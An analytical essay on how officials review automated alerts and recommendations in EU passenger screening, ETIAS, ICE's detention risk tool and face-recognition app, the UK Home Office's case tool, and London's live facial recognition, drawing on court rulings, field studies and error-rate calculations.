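The judgment also excludes self-learning systems that can change their criteria, or the weight of each criterion, without human intervention or review. The Court reasoned first that criteria a program rewrites for itself are not "pre-determined", as the directive requires. It also objected that such systems are opaque. If nobody can tell why a program flagged a passenger, the reviewer has nothing to check, and the passenger cannot show a judge that the result was discriminatory. Amoore likewise objects that officials cannot see the weights behind a score, but the Court treated this opacity as a reason to exclude a type of software.

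The scope of the exclusion is debatable. An agency could train a model on old records, freeze it, and have people approve it before use. Its criteria would then no longer change by themselves, which would weaken the argument based on the word "pre-determined". The argument based on opacity would still apply if the people who approved the model could not explain its results.

The Court set out fairly detailed duties for the human review. Criteria must take account of circumstances that count in a passenger's favour as well as those that count against them. They may not disadvantage people of a particular ethnic origin or religion, even if the wording is neutral. Each unit needs enough staff, objective standards for reviewing alerts, and a record of what its reviewers did. A reviewer who finds no basis for reasonable suspicion must drop the case. When a reviewer's conclusion differs from the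 automated result, the police must give preference to the reviewer's conclusion.

These rules make reviewers independent of the computer but leave them little room for personal intuition, because the Court also wanted every reviewer in a unit to treat similar cases alike. A traveller must be able to understand enough about how the criteria work to decide whether to go to court, although the authorities need not reveal the criteria at that stage. If the traveller sues, the judge must be able to examine all the grounds and evidence, including the criteria, and so must the traveller, except where state security is at risk.

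### How governments responded

Flights within the EU became the main point of conflict. By 2020 all but one of the participating countries had told the Commission that they were collecting data on these flights. After the ruling, the Czech government, then chairing meetings of EU ministers, wrote that there were "strong operational reasons" to continue. Several governments saw significant disadvantages in screening only selected flights, and the Czech government suggested looking for alternatives that might comply with the judgment, according to Agence Europe's *Application of PNR Directive to intra-EU flights*. In November 2022 members of the European Parliament complained that governments were trying to get round the ruling. The Commission replied that the governments wanted to comply, according to Agence Europe's *Commission assures MEPs that Member States want to comply*.

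Compliance has been slow. Almost three years after the judgment, the EDPB's *Statement 2/2025 on the implementation of the PNR Directive* (2025) still recommended how countries should change their laws. The board considered those changes urgent, as Malta's data protection authority, the IDPC, reported in *EDPB adopts statement on the implementation of the PNR directive* (2025). When the board reissued the statement in July 2026, it changed only a footnote. Passengers therefore cannot assume that every unit already reviews alerts the way the Court described.

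In 2020 every country's law required a human to verify automated matches, but four countries had not correctly written the ban on discriminatory criteria into law.

### Travel permits and the Entry/Exit System

The European Travel Information and Authorisation System, ETIAS, would screen travellers even earlier. Visitors who do not need a visa, such as Britons and Americans, would have to apply online for a €20 permit before travelling. Under the regulation that created ETIAS in 2018, a computer checks each application against EU and Interpol databases, a watchlist of people with suspected links to terrorism or serious crime, and a set of screening rules. If nothing matches, the system issues the permit without an official seeing the application.

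ETIAS would automate most approvals, but people review an application when the computer finds a match. Staff at a central unit in Frontex, the EU's border agency, first check whether the matching data belong to the applicant. If they do, or if there is any doubt, officials in one of the member states examine the application by hand. They normally have 96 hours from the time of the application, and longer if they ask for more documents or an interview. They may not automatically refuse someone for matching a screening rule, and a person would make every decision to refuse.

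The screening rules compare applicants with groups that the authorities consider risky, using details such as age range, nationality, place of residence and occupation. One source of information about those groups is the Entry/Exit System, which replaces passport stamps with a digital record of each visitor's face, fingerprints and border crossings. It began work on 12 October 2025 and became fully operational on 10 April 2026, according to *Algorithmic Truth-Making* (Eskiduman, 2026). Its records can show which groups have overstayed unusually often, but a rule based on groups will still flag many people who intend to go home on time.

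Eskiduman expects linked databases to make mistakes harder to challenge, because a wrong match can spread from one system to another and no single official has made the whole assessment. Nobody can yet test this on ETIAS, which the EU postponed indefinitely in August 2026 (Euronews, *Europe has officially delayed the roll-out of the ETIAS travel permit indefinitely*, 2026). On 17 October, Rowland (2026) wrote in *ETIAS* that the system still had no launch date and was now unlikely to start in 2026.

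### What officials do with the alerts

Statistics on how many alerts reviewers reject don't show how they decide. For *Decisions at the data border*, Hall (2017) interviewed 25 people who processed alerts at a European targeting centre that Hall agreed not to identify. Police, immigration and customs staff worked there around the clock in an open-plan office. For security reasons Hall could not watch them work, so the study relies on their own accounts.

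A processor started with a list of possible watchlist matches and compared each one with passport, visa and other records. If a match seemed genuine, a senior colleague checked it before alerting the airport. The software scored matches from 91 to 100, but one processor said that 91 really meant no match and that even 100 was sometimes wrong. The software treated the birth years 2001 and 2011 as close because only one digit differed. Much of the job was clearing up errors like this, which the same processor called very boring.

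Processors needed knowledge that was not in the system to assess some alerts. One alert concerned a man called Mohammed Ali, born on 1 January 1990. The processor knew that the name was extremely common and that 1 January is often entered when a birthday is unknown. The man on the watchlist was Afghan, while the passenger was flying to northern Iraq, where the processor thought no Afghan would want to go, so the processor dismissed the alert. The name and birthday were good reasons to doubt the match, but the belief about Afghans was a generalisation about a nationality. In another case, the same kind of belief could have counted against an innocent traveller.

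Processors also looked for ordinary explanations. A frequent flyer on a budget airline to the Mediterranean might be a cigarette smuggler, a golfer or someone who lives abroad. Sometimes processors formed their own suspicions. One described how an official checking a known smuggler, on a flight the system had drawn attention to, might notice a passenger with the same surname whose travel history looked even worse.

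Even so, former border officers at the centre felt that they had lost discretion. At the border they could, for example, let someone leave voluntarily instead of detaining them, but at the centre they could only pass an alert on or drop it. One senior processor said that junior staff "shouldn't actually be taking decisions at all". Another described the job as giving a decision to somebody else so that they could make a further decision. When everyone in the chain thinks the next person makes the real decision, an innocent traveller may struggle to find anyone who will take responsibility for it.

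Under the centre's discipline, claiming a match and then failing to follow the procedure was worse than missing a suspect. One processor thought staff would get away with not noticing something at all. Staff therefore had a reason to handle the listed alerts correctly, but much less reason to look beyond the list. Some found the pace of arriving flights stressful, though one processor wore slippers and listened to music while working through the matches on night shifts.

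Hall argues that "discretion" in its usual sense does not describe this work well. The word comes from the Latin *discretio*, which early Christian writers used for the ability to tell a divine vision from a diabolical one. The theologian Jean Gerson, who wrote a treatise on the subject in 1401, held that no general rule could do this infallibly. The processors had a similar problem in working out who was behind the data and why a rule had picked that person. The comparison describes the difficulty well but offers little help with accountability, because Gerson's solution was to trust the experience and intuition of the Church authorities, and a traveller could hardly challenge a decision made on that basis in court.

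*‘When something doesn’t fit the story’* (Fabritius, 2024) examines how Finnish border guards decide whether to let a traveller through or send them for further inspection. It draws on interviews with guards and observation of training at their academy. The guards said that technology had not challenged their discretion. They judged the person, the documents, the setting and the traveller's story together, and became suspicious when the story did not fit or did not feel right. In their view, data systems supplied only part of the information they needed.

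The difference arises partly because a guard can question a traveller and watch them answer, while Hall's processors had only a screen. But guards also have a motive to play down the technology, since Fabritius found that they based their professional worth on this kind of judgement. The two studies show that officials still interpret and doubt what they see, but neither measures how often they are right. A feeling that a story does not fit may reflect years of experience or a dislike of certain travellers, and it is harder to review than a written criterion.

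### Judgement before the system runs

In *Political accountability at the digital border*, a 2023 post, Singler argues that people also deliberate when they design, choose and buy a system, even if human judgement may seem to be disappearing at the border desk. One example is a border control system that the International Organization for Migration developed and Nigeria uses. Some of the organisation's officials argued against expanding it because Nigeria lacked strong legal protection against discrimination and other abuses, but they lost the argument. Singler writes that the harm such systems do may be unintended but is rarely unforeseen, so the people who chose them can be held to account for it.

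European passenger screening gives analysts time for this earlier kind of judgement. Some units test new criteria on old records and discard those that produce matches unrelated to terrorism or serious crime. In many units a data protection officer helps to develop and review the criteria. Even at Hall's targeting centre, users could set the system to look for particular things, such as passengers who had bought their ticket three days before flying. Judgement has shrunk at the desk, but it has also moved to an earlier stage, where colleagues have more time to disagree.

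Deliberation about a rule has weaknesses too. The travellers it will affect take no part in it and usually never learn what the rule was. Analysts cannot learn which of the alerts they passed on produced no result if the police do not report back. The CJEU requires units to use their experience to reduce false alerts, which is difficult when they hear so little about the outcomes.

Designers also cannot know some facts in advance. An analyst who writes a rule about last-minute tickets can foresee that it will flag people flying to funerals, and can add a condition that exempts most of them. But the analyst cannot know which future passengers will be flying to a funeral, so somebody still has to find out after the alert arrives.

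## Recommendations and face matches in immigration enforcement

An official who discovers something the system missed must also be able to act on it. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses a tool that recommends whether to detain or release the people it arrests, and a phone app that identifies people by their faces. The UK Home Office, which runs the immigration system, uses a tool that recommends the next step in a migrant's case. Officials can formally disagree with all three tools, but how hard that is depends on what the tool can recommend, how much work disagreeing takes and what other evidence the agency lets them consider.

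### How ICE's detention tool works

ICE normally has 48 hours after an arrest to decide whether to hold someone while the immigration courts consider their deportation. The law requires detention for some people, such as those with certain convictions. ICE may detain the others, release them on a bond of at least $1,500, or release them without one. Regulations require an officer to decide each case individually. To be released, the person must satisfy the officer that they are not dangerous and will turn up for hearings.

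In January 2013 the government introduced the Risk Classification Assessment (RCA) nationally to help with these decisions. Reformers hoped it would reduce unnecessary detention. *Injustice and the Disappearance of Discretionary Detention under Trump* (Koulish and Evans, 2020) describes its four parts. An officer first records any special vulnerability, such as pregnancy or serious mental illness. The software then checks whether the law requires detention. It scores the person's danger to the public, mostly from criminal records in an FBI database. Finally, it scores the risk that the person will abscond, originally from facts such as family ties, length of residence and a stable address.

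The RCA converts each of the two risk scores to low, medium or high, and the combination determines the recommendation. At first the RCA could recommend detention without bond, detention with the option of bond, or release, or it could leave the choice to a supervisor. The officer agrees or disagrees with the recommendation, and a supervisor makes the final decision. Officers have to give reasons only if they disagree.

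That extra step did not stop officers who wanted to detain someone. *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (Hausman, 2025) found that officers overrode recommendations to release well over half the time, but almost never overrode recommendations to detain. In one set of criminal bail decisions that Hausman cites, judges overrode only 12% of release recommendations but more than half of detention recommendations. Hausman suggests that ICE officers may behave differently because they lack a judge's independence. They may also expect more trouble if they release someone who disappears than if they detain someone who would have come to court.

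### Changing the recommendation

ICE judged the RCA partly by how often staff overrode it. Koulish and Evans argue that this gave the tool's designers a reason to make its recommendations match supervisors' decisions, whether or not the supervisors were right about the risk. The designers could change the points for each fact, the seriousness rating of each offence, the thresholds between risk levels, or the recommendation for each combination of levels. Any of these changes could affect thousands of people without a new law.

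In February 2015, under President Obama, ICE stopped the RCA from recommending bond. It also began treating drug possession as a medium danger and made the date of entry the main test of flight risk, so recent arrivals could no longer count as low risk. In June 2017, under President Trump, ICE removed the recommendation to release. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which oversees ICE, said the change brought the tool into line with an executive order against "catch and release", according to the ABA Journal's *ICE risk assessment tool now only recommends 'detain'*. DHS gave this policy reason and did not mention better predictions. The method behind the recommendations became public only when *Manipulating Risk* (Evans and Koulish, 2020) published it.

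Hausman (2020), in *Declaration of David Hausman*, analysed 20,433 decisions by ICE's New York office for lawyers who were suing the agency. The data came from ICE. These percentages follow from the yearly counts, and "low-risk" means that the RCA rated a person low for both danger and flight:

| Year | Everyone: released or offered bond | Low-risk people: released or offered bond | Low-risk people: RCA recommended release |
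|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 40% | 56% | 37% |
| 2014 | 40% | 65% | 71% |
| 2015 | 8% | 24% | 64% |
| 2016 | 6% | 42% | 73% |
| 2017 | 3% | 15% | 61% |
| 2018 | 1% | 3% | 0% |
| 2019, to September | 2% | 4% | 0% |

Before the change in June 2017, the office released about 16% of people and offered bond to another 13%. Afterwards it released less than 2% and offered bond to less than 0.1%. Among low-risk people, releases fell from 40% to 3%, and bond offers from 7% to 1%.

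The 2017 change mattered less than these before-and-after averages suggest. Most of the fall came in 2015, the year ICE removed the bond recommendation and tightened the scoring. By 2017, staff were also rejecting most recommendations to release low-risk people. The RCA made 148 of these recommendations that year, all before the June change, but the office released or offered bond to only 36 low-risk people in the whole year. It therefore detained at least 112 of the 148 without bond, or about three in four.

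Koulish and Evans found a similar pattern among everyone the RCA rated a low danger to the public. Supervisors overrode about 15% of recommendations for this group in February 2017 and almost 40% in May. The override rate fell quickly in June, when the tool stopped recommending release. In their view, officers had in effect trained the algorithm by disagreeing with it.

The new version did not usually recommend detaining low-risk people either. In 2018 it left the decision to a supervisor in 144 of 163 such cases, and the office released only five people. The software's recommendations alone therefore cannot explain the detentions.

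But the change did affect decisions. In a 2025 study, Hausman compared cases shortly before and after 5 June 2017, assuming that nothing else relevant changed abruptly then. The share of people whom ICE released, with or without bond, fell from about 10% to about 5%. Officers disagreed with recommendations to detain slightly more often, but supervisors became more likely to reverse officers' decisions to release. The same update changed the flight-risk scores and made the tool refer far fewer cases to supervisors, so Hausman could not isolate the effect of removing the release recommendation.

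Officers who preferred detention thus helped to change the tool, and the new version made release less likely even when an officer favoured it. Automation bias can explain only part of this, because staff who trusted the software too much would also have followed its advice to release people.

### Velesaca v. Decker

In February 2020 Jose Velesaca and Abraham Uzategui, whom ICE had detained in New York, sued on behalf of everyone in their position. They argued that ICE's New York office had a secret policy of releasing almost nobody, although the law required individual decisions. ICE denied this. A senior official in the office said that officers considered each person's circumstances. The official added that 2,108 of the 2,477 people the office had arrested in the 2019 financial year had a conviction or pending criminal charges, and that more people nationwide were failing to turn up for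 hearings.

Those facts could justify a high detention rate. But in *Velesaca v. Wolf*, Judge Alvin Hellerstein objected that ICE had shown no abrupt change in them around 2017 that would explain the fall in releases. Arrests of people with no criminal background had in fact risen. ICE also pointed out that the RCA was leaving more cases to supervisors, but this did not explain why the supervisors released so few people. Hellerstein found that a no-release policy probably existed, and temporarily barred the office from applying stricter practices than it had used before 6 June 2017. Those earlier practices were already strict, as the office had released or offered bond to only 6% of people in 2016.

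People in detention could ask an immigration judge to release them, but this took time. On 18 February, ICE arrested Uzategui, who had overstayed a visitor's visa and faced a charge of petty theft. He first saw a judge on 3 March, and the judge gave him until 9 April to consult a lawyer and prepare a request for bond. Velesaca had a bond hearing on 4 March, but the judge refused to release him because of his record of drink-driving. According to the lawsuit, however, judges released about 40% of detained people on bond once they held a proper hearing.

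The two sides settled the case in March 2022, and ICE admitted no wrongdoing. The RCA still could not recommend release on its own. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order of Dismissal and Settlement* (2022) required the office to remind officers that they could always consider release and bond, and that the tool was "not the final decisionmaker". It also required officers to complete a worksheet and note their main considerations, which now applied even when they agreed with a recommendation to detain.

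This made little measurable difference. Newsday reported that the office released 0.8% of people and set bond for 0.4% between March 2022 and February 2025. Joe Biden was president for most of that time, so the practice outlasted the administration that had removed the release recommendation. According to City Limits, Hellerstein found in August 2025 that ICE was violating the settlement and ordered it to draw up a compliance plan with the plaintiffs' lawyers. The Bronx Defenders' *Federal Judge Orders ICE to Follow the Law* adds that court monitoring would be extended by a day for each day ICE failed to comply.

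### When rejecting takes more work

The Home Office's tool, Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), applies if-then rules to case records and recommends the next action for an official to consider. A rule might pick out people with failed appeals and valid passports. In a decision on an information request, the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, quotes the Home Office as saying that the tool saves staff from searching for the next suitable case and leaves them more time for casework.

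The campaign group Privacy International obtained an impact assessment, manuals for caseworkers and managers, and a training guide, which it lists in its *ICO complaint against the UK's automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* (2025). It concluded from these documents that accepting a recommendation is "so much easier and less work" than examining it critically and rejecting it. Officials also have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance. Neither point by itself shows that officials must write down a reason for rejecting a recommendation but not for accepting one, as ICE's officers had to with the RCA.

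A small difference in effort between accepting and rejecting a recommendation can matter a lot when officials have targets. Suppose an official has to deal with 42 recommendations in a seven-hour day, or one every ten minutes. Checking and accepting a recommendation takes ten minutes, but checking and rejecting one takes twenty. An official who rejects six will finish only 36 cases, even if all six rejections were right. An official who is behind can catch up by accepting recommendations without checking them.

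Asking officials to explain why they rejected a recommendation can help an agency find bad rules, but officials who accept a bad recommendation leave no such explanation. The agency could ask for a brief reason in both cases, or have a second official review a random sample of acceptances. It could also allow extra time for rejections, so that careful staff do not miss their targets.

Giving officials longer to reverse a rejection than an acceptance is harder to justify. An accepted recommendation may lead to enforcement action against someone, so correcting a mistaken acceptance is at least as important as correcting a mistaken rejection. The longer period also gives managers more opportunity to get rejections changed to acceptances than the reverse.

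The Home Office describes IPIC's output as a recommendation of what the next action "to be considered could be". On that description, the tool organises work and leaves the decision to a caseworker. This is a reasonable defence of the tool if the caseworker examines the whole file. But even a tool that only sets priorities influences whom the Home Office acts against first.

Privacy International complained to the ICO on 18 August 2025 about IPIC and a second tool, which the Home Office uses in reviewing electronic monitoring. According to Computer Weekly, the complaint could lead to a ban on unlawful uses of the tools. The manuals are evidence of how the Home Office designed the process, but not of how often officials accept bad recommendations. A high acceptance rate would not prove that they often do, since most of the recommendations might be sensible. To find out, someone would have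 to recheck a sample of accepted cases without seeing the tool's recommendations.

### From a photograph to an arrest

ICE's app, Mobile Fortify, works much faster. An agent points a phone at someone's face, and the app compares the photograph with government records. It can search databases containing more than 200 million images and show the agent a name, date of birth, nationality and immigration status, according to Straight Arrow News' *Facial recognition app gives ICE access to 200 million images*. Agents can also take fingerprints with the phone's camera.

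ICE gives people no opportunity to decline a face scan, according to a DHS privacy document quoted by the Immigration Policy Tracking Project. The document allows agents to scan people whatever their citizenship, and the government keeps the photographs for 15 years even if they match nobody.

If the app finds no match, it shows no further information about the person, according to a guide by the legal advocacy group Just Futures Law (2026). *You Can't Refuse To Be Scanned by ICE's Facial Recognition App* reports that, according to the DHS document, ICE will then take no action unless "operational circumstances indicate other violations of law". That exception leaves much to the agent's judgement. If the app finds a match and the record shows that the person is in the country unlawfully, the agent may arrest them, and ICE must then decide whether to detain or release them. If the match is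 wrong, ICE could make that decision using another person's immigration history.

Searching a large collection of photographs makes a false match more likely. If each comparison has the same small chance f of producing a false match, and a search makes N independent comparisons, then:

chance of at least one false match = 1 − (1 − f)^N

Suppose the chance of a false match is one in a billion for each comparison and the app searches 200 million images. A person whose photograph is not among them still has about an 18% chance of matching someone else. If the chance per comparison is one in ten billion, this falls to 2%. These rates are invented, and real comparisons are not independent, because relatives look alike and some photographs are poor. But the example illustrates why a system that rarely makes a mistake when it compares two photographs can make many more when it searches millions.

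The app also relies on a system that the government ordinarily uses when people enter or leave the country, according to 404 Media's *Congress Pushes DHS for Details on ICE's New Facial Recognition App*. Travellers at a border post can stand still and face a camera in good light, whereas agents in the street often have to use worse photographs.

In at least one documented case, in Oregon in 2025, officials used the app to try to identify a woman they had detained, and it returned two different names, both incorrect. 404 Media's *ICE's Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice* bases its account on testimony by an official of Customs and Border Protection, the agency that developed the app. One case cannot establish an error rate, but it shows that a match is not definitive proof of identity.

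### Ranking the match above other evidence

An agent could catch many such errors by asking questions and looking at documents. But Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, said ICE officials had described a match as a "definitive" determination of a person's status. They had also said an officer "may ignore evidence of American citizenship", including a birth certificate, if the app indicated that the person was a foreigner, Common Dreams reported.

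This is a second-hand account from a critic of the app, and it describes what officers may do, not necessarily what they do every time. But it attributes the position to ICE officials, and 404 Media also reports that ICE told lawmakers to trust the app over a birth certificate. If agents follow this advice, they will already have dismissed the best reason to disagree with the app, so having plenty of time or an easy way to record a disagreement will not help them.

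ICE's position has some merit. People can borrow or forge documents, and an American birth certificate has no photograph, so it does not prove that the person carrying it is the person it names. A face match could reveal that someone is using another person's papers. This is a reason to consider both kinds of evidence, but it does not justify letting one automatically override the other.

A match also concerns only a person's identity. To establish someone's immigration status, the agent needs both a correct match and a correct, up-to-date record. Suppose the app identifies a man correctly but his record does not yet show that he has become a citizen. The agent would find the mistake by checking his citizenship certificate, but not by comparing his face with the photograph. Just Futures Law warns that the databases behind the app may contain inaccurate information.

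Thompson and two other Democrats, Luis Correa and Shri Thanedar, asked DHS which databases the app searches and what legal basis ICE has for using it inside the country. In January 2026 Thompson introduced a bill to ban such apps except at ports of entry and require the department to destroy biometric data collected from US citizens, as described in Biometric Update's *Lawmakers move to rein in ICE's use of mobile facial recognition*. By June ICE was planning to give the technology to thousands of local police officers, according to Techdirt's *ICE Wants To Hand Out Its Unproven Facial Recognition Tech* (2026). No court appears to have ruled on the app's legality by December 2026.

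## Live facial recognition in London

An ICE agent chooses a person and then uses an app to identify them. The Metropolitan Police (the Met), London's largest force, instead draws up a watchlist first, then points cameras at a street and compares everyone who walks past with the faces on the list. Officers can check a face match on the spot, which they can't do with a prediction. Researchers have observed officers trying to do this, and the Met publishes figures on its errors.

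### From the application form to the street

The Met's current policy took effect on 11 September 2024. Holgate and Farbey (2026), the judges in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*, describe it in detail because campaigners had challenged its legality. An officer who wants to use the cameras applies in writing, usually to search a crime hotspot, protect an event or find someone who, according to intelligence, is nearby. A senior officer reads the crime data and the assessments of how the operation would affect privacy, equality and the local community, and must refuse if a less intrusive method would work. The senior officer decides before the cameras are switched on, and so has time to deliberate but sees only paperwork.

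Staff then build the watchlist. For a crime hotspot, it can include people wanted by the courts, people under certain court orders, and people suspected of serious crimes or of the kinds of offence common there. In 2023 and 2024 the lists held roughly 10,000 to 17,000 names. Staff must delete each list within 24 hours.

The cameras usually sit on a marked van. Software converts each passing face into a set of numbers, compares it with every face on the watchlist and calculates a similarity score. Since 25 July 2024 the threshold has been 0.64. The score measures resemblance, so 0.64 does not mean a 64% chance that two pictures show the same person. If a face scores below the threshold, the software deletes its numbers immediately.

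An operator watches the live footage, in which the software blurs every face that has not produced an alert. The blurring protects the privacy of passers-by, but it also prevents the operator from recognising a wanted person whom the software has missed.

After an alert, specially trained officers compare the two photographs and decide whether the match is plausible. *How does live facial recognition work* reports that officers waiting nearby receive both photographs, the suspect's name and the alleged crime on their mobile devices. They must consider whether something about the person, the equipment or the surroundings could have caused a false alert. The policy forbids them to stop people automatically, but there is a "general expectation" that they will speak to anyone whose match passes this check. An alert alone is not supposed to justify an arrest, a search or detention.

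How long officers have to check a match depends largely on where they stand. In early trials at a shopping centre in Stratford, east London, officers waited so close to the cameras that a matched person walked past them within seconds of the alert. Officers who wait further away give their colleagues more time to compare the pictures, but are more likely to lose the person in the crowd. The person can see the van and the warning signs, but learns of the alert only when an officer approaches.

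### What researchers saw in the trials

The Met tested the technology ten times between 2016 and 2019, on real suspects and an unselected public. Fussey, Davies and Innes (2021), in *'Assisted' Facial Recognition and the Reinvention of Suspicion and Discretion*, combine fieldwork from the last six London trials with fieldwork in South Wales. The researchers sat in the vans and watched officers respond to alerts. In London they recorded the following:

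| Trial | Alerts | Officers judged credible | Identity check proved correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stratford, June 2018 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Stratford, July 2018 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Soho, 17 December 2018 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Soho, 18 December 2018 | 9 | 3 | 1 |
| Romford, January 2019 | 9 | 7 | 4 |
| Romford, February 2019 | 15 | 9 | 3 |
| Total | 43 | 27 | 9 |

An earlier account of the same trials, Fussey and Murray's *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial of Live Facial Recognition Technology* (2019), counts 42 alerts, of which officers believed 26 and 8 were confirmed correct. The figures differ because this report leaves out the second alert for a man who walked past the cameras twice in one afternoon at Romford. Officers lost four of the 26 people in the crowd and stopped the other 22, of whom 14 had been wrongly identified.

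Identity checks showed that 14 of the 42 alerts were false and eight were correct. Nobody checked the identity of the other 20 people, four of whom got away and 16 of whom officers dismissed after looking at the pictures. Some of those 20 matches may have been correct, so the true share of false alerts lies between 33% and 81%.

The figures for the people officers stopped are more reliable. Officers were supposed to accept a match if it was more likely than not to be right. If they had judged this well, more than half of the 22 people stopped should have been correctly matched, but only 36% were. With so few stops, chance could explain some of the gap, but the fieldwork suggests other reasons.

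No officer rejected an alert until midway through the third of the six trials. At briefings, senior staff told officers that human judgement was critical, but also that the system was "100% effective" at spotting the people on the list. During one trial in Soho, the radio and tablets failed, so an officer in the van ran after a man across Leicester Square. Afterwards it was obvious that the man had no moles, unlike the suspect, and that his eyes were a different colour. Boredom may also have contributed to officers accepting alerts. At the second Stratford trial, the system produced only one alert in a ten-hour day, and officers pursued a woman who turned out not to be the suspect.

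Fussey and Murray describe a "presumption to intervene", meaning that officers tended to act on an alert unless someone found a convincing reason not to. Sometimes officers radioed a description to colleagues on the street while still discussing whether the match was credible, and every time this happened, someone tried to stop the person. If officers in the van disagreed, the practice was to intervene.

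At Romford, adding a second check made this worse. Officers on the street received alerts on handheld devices at the same time as officers in the van. The street officers never rejected a match that the van officers had accepted, but they often stopped people whose matches the van officers had rejected or were still discussing. In one case, five plainclothes officers surrounded a 14-year-old boy in school uniform and led him by the wrists into a side street before the officers in the van had decided that the match was not credible.

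Two reviewers reduce false stops only if both of them have to agree. Suppose each reviewer accepts a false alert with probability a, and they judge independently:

chance of a false stop if both must accept = a²

chance of a false stop if either may accept = 1 − (1 − a)²

If each reviewer accepts 30% of false alerts, the first arrangement lets through 9% of them and the second 51%, compared with 30% for a single reviewer. The Romford officers worked under something close to the second arrangement, although the Met had intended the handheld devices as an extra safeguard.

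However, the officers in the van who doubted matches were sometimes wrong. In Soho, an officer had just decided that a man was the wrong age to be the suspect when a colleague, who had not waited for that decision, stopped the man and found that he was the suspect. At Romford, officers in the van rejected another match that proved correct. Under a rule requiring both reviewers to agree, police would have let both men go.

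Officers in South Wales were much more willing to reject the software's alerts than officers in London. At the 2017 Champions League football final in Cardiff, the software produced 2,632 alerts, many of them based on poor photographs from foreign police forces, and officers judged only 78 credible. There were too many alerts for officers to follow up every one. At a later event, one operator grew visibly frustrated with the lack of correct alerts and began to trust the system less.

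### Suspicion that starts with a list

Fussey and colleagues call what they saw "bureaucratic suspicion", a term they take from the sociologist David Matza. Such suspicion starts from the people already in police records, rather than from a particular incident such as a burglary, and so tends to lead back to the same people. With live facial recognition, the software makes the first suggestion of whom to suspect.

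Police still use their judgement at many points. In South Wales, they added suspected concert pickpockets to a watchlist as a precaution. In Soho, officers tried to add local "characters" known for antisocial behaviour. The Met chose the site in Stratford partly because cameras were easy to install there, although the worst crime hotspot was almost half a mile away. In Leicester Square it wanted to tackle crime linked to nightlife, but the cameras worked poorly in the dark, so it ran the trial by day.

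Officers were told to ignore the similarity score and compare the faces, but many read high scores aloud, and in London a high score sometimes settled disagreements about a match. Some officers also considered the alleged offence, which has no bearing on whether two faces match. Both the score and the offence can influence the person who is supposed to be checking the match.

The watchlist could be wrong even when the system matched a face correctly. One man stopped in Soho said the courts had already dealt with the offence he was listed for. Officers arrested him for a less serious offence that probably would not have put him on the list. A man at Romford was on the list but was no longer wanted for any offence.

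Officers also became suspicious of people who appeared to be avoiding the cameras. Of the eight arrests at the first Romford trial, four began this way and only two followed alerts from the van. One of the four people proved to be on the watchlist, and police arrested the other three for drug offences. Another passer-by covered his face, argued with officers and received a £90 fine for a public order offence. Although the Met had described these operations as trials, people could not decline to take part without risking police attention, as they normally could in a trial.

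### Two error rates

The Met adopted the technology permanently in January 2020, and its results since then look very different. Between September 2024 and September 2025, by the force's count, the cameras scanned 3,147,436 faces and produced 2,077 alerts. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* reports 962 arrests and ten false alerts. These figures give two error rates:

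false alerts per face scanned = 10 / 3,147,436 = 0.0003%, or 1 in 315,000

false alerts per alert = 10 / 2,077 = 0.5%, or 1 in 208

The Met publicises the average chance that someone walking past the cameras will trigger a false alert. Researchers who studied the trials, and critics who quoted them, used the chance that an alert has picked out the wrong person. This second rate is more useful to an officer about to stop someone.

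The rate of unconfirmed matches in London's live facial recognition trials depended heavily on whether it was calculated from the people approached or the faces scanned. Yeung and Li (2025) report in *From wild west to responsible AI testing in the wild* that the ten trials scanned about 18,260 faces and led officers to approach people 27 times, with ten matches confirmed. The other 17 amount to 63% of the people approached but only 0.09% of the faces scanned. A supporter could have accurately quoted the lower figure and an opponent the higher one, leaving the public with opposite impressions.

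South West Londoner, citing deployment records, reports that the share of alerts that were false also fell, from 87.5% in 2020 to 0.56% in 2025. The trials tested a system that the Met no longer runs, so they do not show that most alerts are wrong today.

Much of the improvement probably comes from the threshold, which was 0.55 during the trials. Fussey and Murray list the score of every alert at Soho and Romford, and none of the nine people whom officers stopped by mistake there scored above 0.60. A threshold of 0.64 would have spared all nine, including the schoolboy. It would also have missed five of the eight people whom the system identified correctly, and neither error rate includes such misses. The comparison is rough, since the Met may have changed the software and scores from different versions may not be equivalent.

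The size of the watchlist also affects the number of false matches. In 2023 the National Physical Laboratory, a government measurement institute, tested the Met's software at a threshold of 0.6. With 1,000 people on the watchlist, the software falsely matched about 1 in 60,000 people who were not on it, rising to 1 in 6,000 with a list of 10,000. At the higher rate, three million passers-by would produce around 500 false alerts, so the Met's reported total of ten is a very good result.

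Critics also question the purpose of correct alerts. Big Brother Watch (2025), a civil liberties group, points out that most of the people the system flagged were not wanted for arrest. The Met's figures support this, since the 962 arrests were 46% of the alerts. But many people are on the list because a court has restricted what they may do. In July 2025 an alert in Lewisham led officers to a registered sex offender whom a court had forbidden to hide his internet history. They checked his phone and found that he was hiding it, and he went to prison. Officers may also stop people on the list who are obeying their restrictions, to make sure that they are. *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty* (2026), an eyewitness report in The Star, describes officers in Victoria briefly questioning a man and letting him go. The police said later that the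 alert concerned court restrictions and not a warrant.

### Doubting a system that is usually right

An officer in London who believes every alert today will be right more than 99 times in 100, whereas one who did so at the Cardiff final would soon have been proved wrong. An officer who handles five alerts a shift in London will see a false one about once every 40 shifts.

Such an officer has good reason to trust the system. The Met reports that officers did not stop four of the ten people who triggered false alerts. If officers also wrongly dismissed 1% of the 2,067 correct alerts, they would have rejected four false matches and about 21 true ones, so about five in six rejections would have been mistakes. Officers who heard about these results would learn to doubt the system less and, on average, would make better decisions.

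Officers may stop checking alerts properly if errors become rare. Fussey and colleagues argue that raising the threshold gives the algorithm more of the decision, because it leaves officers with less to sort out. The trials offer some indirect support for this concern. Operators in South Wales lost trust after seeing many bad matches, and London officers rejected alerts more often after a colleague had rejected the first one. If experience of error makes people more careful, years without it could make them less so. Four rejections out of ten show that officers were still checking in 2025, but the sample is too small to support further conclusions.

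The Met could measure this by occasionally sending officers pairs of photographs that it knows do not match and recording how many they accept. It would need to tell officers that a pair was a test before they approached anyone. These tests would also give officers regular practice at rejecting false matches.

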